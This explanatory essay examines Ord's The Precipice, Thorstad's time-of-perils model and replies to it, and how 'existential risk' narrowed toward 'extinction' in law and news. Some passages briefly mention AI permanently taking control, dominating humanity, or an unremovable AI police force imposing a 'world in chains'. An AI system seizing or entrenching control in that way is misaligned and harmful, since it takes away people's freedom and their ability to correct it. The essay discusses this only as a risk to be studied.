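Existential security is the first phase of Ord's grand strategy for humanity. In the second phase, the long reflection, people would take as long as they needed to work out what the best future would be, and in the third they would pursue it. A civilisation that was already safe would have time for this reflection, and Ord puts it before action because some choices, such as how to use the resources of other star systems, may be impossible to reverse.

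Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether the long reflection would end up looking like ordinary politics. Ord agreed that political debate is very poor and falls far short of his goal of reaching conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years. If some disagreements about values prove permanent, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. He hopes that thoughtful discussion can make a lot of progress before anyone has the power to act on the results, since few people fight over plans they cannot carry out.

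The phases may not happen in this order. If advanced AI is what makes the world safe, people will have to decide what it should value before the long reflection has properly begun, and that decision may be hard to undo.

### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model to show how much depends on later centuries being safer. Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, credited the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Adamczewski replied in a comment under the paper's forum version that the model was Ord's and that Ord had published it as an appendix to *The Precipice*.

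The model assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, that the risk per century is always r, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 5v if r is 1/6 and 99v if r is 1/100. If people removed all of this century's risk but left the risk in later centuries unchanged, these values would rise to 6v and 100v, a gain of exactly v in both cases. The gain is the same because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

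Measuring the reduction in percentage points makes the result even less favourable to people who think the risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth v when r is 1/100, but only 0.06v when r is 1/6.

Thorstad concludes that high estimates such as Ord's tend to weaken the case for treating existential risk as an overwhelming priority. He tests several ways to rescue that case, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number in the sequence, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains only 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5v. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of v.

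Removing this century's risk is worth much more if risk then falls sharply. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and then drops permanently to 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. Surviving this century would secure a future worth about 10,000v, so removing this century's risk would gain a sixth of that, about 1,670v. Thorstad calls the belief that such a fall is coming the "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

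In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk were 20 percent per century until the dangerous period ended:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
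| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The period of high risk has to be short, and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

### Whether the risk will fall

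Ord expects the Precipice to last no more than a handful of centuries, since humanity cannot survive such a high risk for much longer. The period could end in catastrophe, but Ord also makes a more hopeful argument based on moral change. Environmentalism and concern for animals moved from the margins to common morality within about a generation, and almost every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the environmental movement's start. He thinks that the case for protecting the future is just as compelling and that few people have heard it yet.

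Koehler replied that factory farming and climate change had both got worse even as more people came to care about them. Ord pointed to Britain's rapid move away from coal, but accepted that people can be persuaded by a moral argument without acting on it. He had also expected a clear danger to unite humanity, but later concluded from Covid that such unity lasts only a few months.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that Ord never explains why humanity would become much wiser, or how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so dramatically. For example, he argues that a united humanity would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and so about 20 times as much reason to act. For China and India, which each have more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more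 than that. But his comparison is loose, because a twentyfold increase in motivation need not produce a twentyfold fall in risk. If a cheap measure could prevent most engineered pandemics, a modest increase in motivation might be enough to get governments to adopt it.

Thorstad also considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In Aschenbrenner's model, this eventually drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks Ord identifies come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it. The result also depends on societies spending optimally, and Ord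 thinks they spend far too little on reducing existential risk.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these contribute almost nothing to Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would stop a superintelligent machine or a determined group of bioterrorists. A reader of the forum version replied that an engineered disease would be unlikely to reach Mars before the settlers heard about it, and that they would already be living behind airlocks. This reply is reasonable for pandemics but does little to address AI, the largest risk in Ord's table.

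Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future, gave one of the fullest replies in a 2022 comment, which the EA Forum's encyclopedia reproduces in its entry *Time of perils*. Shulman expects advanced technology to make civilisation robust. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks, and well-aligned AI would block hostile AI. AI systems could also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad deliberately left AI out of his paper, so he did not address what may be the most important route to safety.

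Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50 percent and argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will not reach it. The simple model supports this argument. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and it otherwise stays at one in six, removing this century's risk is worth about 18v. If the risk would instead drop to one in a million, the figure is nearly 1,700v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, similarly quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

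But the risk has to stay low. If it returned to one in six for one century in every hundred, humanity would survive for fewer than 600 centuries on average, instead of about 10,000.

Another reply in the forum discussion is that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent. The average is about 10 percent. If humanity is still here after 20 centuries, the risk is almost certainly the lower one, and the estimate falls to about 0.3 percent. A high estimate today therefore doesn't imply an equally high one for the distant future. But this doesn't restore the value of acting now, because the risk is constant in both cases, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only v in either. The gain would be large only if the risk were high now and low later.

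In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether leading longtermists had replied more formally. The economist Philip Trammell answered that earlier work had already refuted all of Thorstad's important arguments, though the example he worked through concerned a different paper. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed back to Shulman's comment. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time.

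Shulman's reply raises a problem for Ord in particular. An AI police force that nobody can remove might keep existential risk low for billions of years, but the wrong people could also use it to impose the "world in chains" that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. To provide existential security in Ord's sense, the force would have to prevent catastrophes permanently while leaving people free to change almost everything else.

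## How the book spread the vocabulary, and how usage has shifted

Philosophers adopted nearly all of Ord's terms, while politicians mostly took one number and one image from the book. Many of those politicians would have met the phrase "existential risk" elsewhere. Many people now use the phrase to mean only extinction, so Ord's one in six appears to be the chance of extinction alone.

### Early reception

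An early review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the book using Ord's terms, including the Precipice, existential security and the long reflection. It recommends the book as the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on the subject. The reviewer mainly disagrees with Ord's view that most ethical questions can wait until humanity is safe.

Ord thinks they can wait because very different moral views support reducing existential risk now. A catastrophe would harm people alive today and deprive future people of good lives. Earlier generations made sacrifices to build civilisation, and people today might repay them by passing it on. Ord also argues that humanity, like an individual, should be prudent, and that humans may be the only rational beings in the universe.

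The reviewer replies that some common moral views do not fit this account. One holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. On that view, a peaceful extinction might be welcome because it would prevent many miserable lives, while a permanent dystopia would be terrible. The reviewer therefore expects wider agreement on preventing dystopia than on preventing extinction, and suspects that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks. Ord's appeal to keeping humanity's options open only partly answers this objection, since humanity might survive into a terrible future it cannot end.

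### Johnson and Leigh

In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021), Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. Scaled to an 80-year life, humanity is 16. He quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", and told governments to grow up before the climate summit in Glasgow that November.

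Johnson's speech shows that Ord's image of an adolescent humanity had reached a head of government, but little more. Johnson did not mention existential risk or Ord's one-in-six estimate. He applied the image to climate change, which Ord considers 100 times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and mentioned AI only as a way to grow more food.

The number spread more widely than the image. Stern recalls that it made headlines in 2020 and remained influential, and mentions a speech in Melbourne by Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament. Leigh had already used the figure in a 2021 book on existential risk and populism. In an article about the book for the Lowy Institute, *What's the worst that could happen?*, he described the figure as the chance of a "species-ending event" in the next century.

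Leigh returned to the figure in May 2026 in a lecture on the economics of human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors", and then gave Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". The news agency AAP reported both statements in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. But Ord's figure also covers collapses and dystopias that people survive.

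Leigh also allowed that a disaster might belong in the same category as extinction if it ruled out recovery forever. He translated Ord's "longterm potential" for economists as the option value of the species' survival. This is close to Ord's meaning, but it leaves out an unrecoverable dystopia, in which people would survive with no good options left.

### Other reasons the term spread

The field was already growing when *The Precipice* was published. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, found that academic publications on these risks increased sharply from around 2010. Research centres on these risks opened at Oxford in 2005 and at Cambridge in 2011. The publication counts are rough because authors also write about "existential risks" to a particular industry, and much of the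 field's own work appears in reports and on internet forums.

Sundaram and Mani attribute some of the recent official attention to Covid and Russia's war in Ukraine. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), the US National Intelligence Council's 2021 *Global Trends* report was the first in the series, which began in the late 1990s, to discuss existential threats. The council wrote of threats that "could damage life on a global scale", which is a much lower threshold than Ord's.

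AI probably did more than any book to bring the subject to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not use the word "existential".

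These causes are hard to separate. Johnson and Leigh both named Ord, so the book certainly influenced them. When an official uses the term "existential risk" without naming a source, it could equally have come from Bostrom, a colleague or the news.

### Official definitions

The US Congress defined existential risk much more narrowly than Ord in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of an annual defence bill. According to the official text on govinfo, existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A separate term, global catastrophic risk, covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

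Under these definitions, the risk of a permanent world tyranny is not an existential risk, because people would survive. It could count as a global catastrophic risk, but so could the risk of a disaster from which the world recovered in fifty years. The Act has no term for permanent losses short of extinction, although in Ord's definition permanence distinguishes existential catastrophes from ordinary disasters. Congress also defined a combined phrase, "global catastrophic and existential threats". A threat can meet that definition without risking human extinction, because it requires only the failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilisation.

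The Act required the government to assess these risks, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND for the analysis. RAND compares the legal definition with Bostrom's and, in a footnote, with Ord's, which it describes as following Bostrom's. In the same footnote, RAND quotes Ord's phrase "failed continuation", his term for futures in which people survive but civilisation is gone or has become a dystopia.

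Even extinction is hard to define. On the strictest view, it happens only when the last person dies, but the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also counted a fall to below 5,000 people. Some thinkers would say that humanity had ended if people survived but a manipulative power had taken away their free will, which would make one kind of dystopia a form of extinction. RAND's researchers responded by considering wellbeing and the stability of institutions as well as deaths, which restored part of what Congress had left out.

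The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's definition, as quoted by RAND, is closer to Ord's. It covers events "leading to either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". But the word "development" resembles Bostrom's "desirable future development" more than anything in Ord, so the wording is weak evidence that the UN took the idea from *The Precipice*.

Sundaram and Mani, by contrast, quote Ord's definition and his distinction between a risk and a catastrophe. But in their introduction they describe existential risks as those that could lead to extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and leave out dystopia. They also quote a 2015 definition from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Under that definition, the death of much of the world's population is existential if the survivors could not rebuild to current living standards.

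| Text | What counts | Permanent collapse | Permanent dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's longterm potential | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Extinction, or mass death with no way to rebuild | Yes | No |
| US Act, 2022 | Human extinction | No | No |
| AI statement, 2023 | Extinction from AI | No | No |
| UN disaster office | Extinction, or an irreversible end of development | Yes | Depends on what "development" includes |
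| Sundaram and Mani, introduction | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Yes | Not mentioned |

Definitions of global catastrophic risk vary even more. RAND cites a paper for the UN disaster office that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 would have met. Sundaram and Mani mention a threshold of 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths today, 80 times the 10 million in the first definition.

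Most of Ord's more specialised terms do not appear in these definitions. The term officials most needed was "existential risk", which Ord had taken from earlier work.

### From "existential" to "extinction"

The narrowing is partly in line with Ord's own advice. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and Ord described "existential risk" as jargon and recommended using "extinction risk" wherever it would work, because everyone understands it. The 2023 statement's use of "extinction" fits this advice if its signatories were worried about extinction.

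Some people say "existential" when they mean only extinction. Aird criticized this usage in his 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, giving examples from blog posts and a podcast. He also found people using the term too broadly, for any global catastrophe. The narrower usage therefore predates ChatGPT, though the warnings of 2023 probably reinforced it. The mistake is easy to make because an "existential" threat sounds like a threat to something's existence.

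Some authors deliberately narrow the term. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* explains that existential risk also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but then uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk because extinction is its subject.

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) went a step further in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* and used "x-risk" for extinction risk from AI alone. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would not count unless AI was responsible. Gowers also told readers that "the probability of x-risk" would mean the probability of extinction by AI, so he used the term for the event as well as the chance of it. He explained these choices openly, and they mislead nobody within the post. But he introduced "x-risk" as a common name for the danger that AI "could kill us all", which suggests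 that many people now understand it this way.

News coverage has also focused on killing. For example, a September 2026 CBS News report, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), put the most extreme outcome in its headline.

Others still recognise that there are outcomes besides extinction but no longer use specific terms for them. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) takes the title phrase from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks what could be as bad as extinction. Benthall comes close to an answer when discussing Hinton's warning that AI might dominate humanity, observing that domination puts something different at risk. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia would have covered much of what Marks left vague, though people can still disagree about whether a given dystopia is as bad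 as extinction.

### What goes missing when the senses are mixed

Leigh's article for the Lowy Institute shows how confusing existential catastrophe with extinction can distort a calculation. Leigh reasons that if humanity faces a one-in-six risk each century, there is a five-in-six chance that humans will not survive to the year 3000. That figure is about right for existential catastrophe, but people could still be alive in 3000 after a collapse or under a tyranny.

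Ord does not divide his total between extinction and the other outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction accounts for 10 percentage points of risk per century and that this risk stays the same even after a collapse or a takeover. The chance that humans still exist after ten centuries is then 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, more than twice what Leigh's calculation implies. Many of those people might live in conditions that Ord would consider catastrophic.

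The economic model in Leigh's 2026 lecture has a related gap. The value of the future is, in essence:

W = E ∫ e^(−rt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it brings, r is the rate at which the future is discounted, E is the expected value, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. S_t stays at 1 in a permanent dystopia, so the formula includes a loss only if people consume less. A rich tyranny that lasted forever would score as high as an equally rich free society. An economist could add a term for freedom, but would first have to recognize that extinction is not the only outcome to model.

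Gowers makes a similar calculation with lives. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is correct for the eight billion people alive today. The same work might also make it less likely that AI permanently takes control while leaving everyone alive, but the calculation would not count this benefit.

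Using the term in different senses could distort choices between policies more than it distorts risk totals. Someone who takes "existential risk" to mean extinction risk could truthfully report that an AI police force nobody can remove had reduced existential risk, even if the total risk in Ord's sense had gone up.
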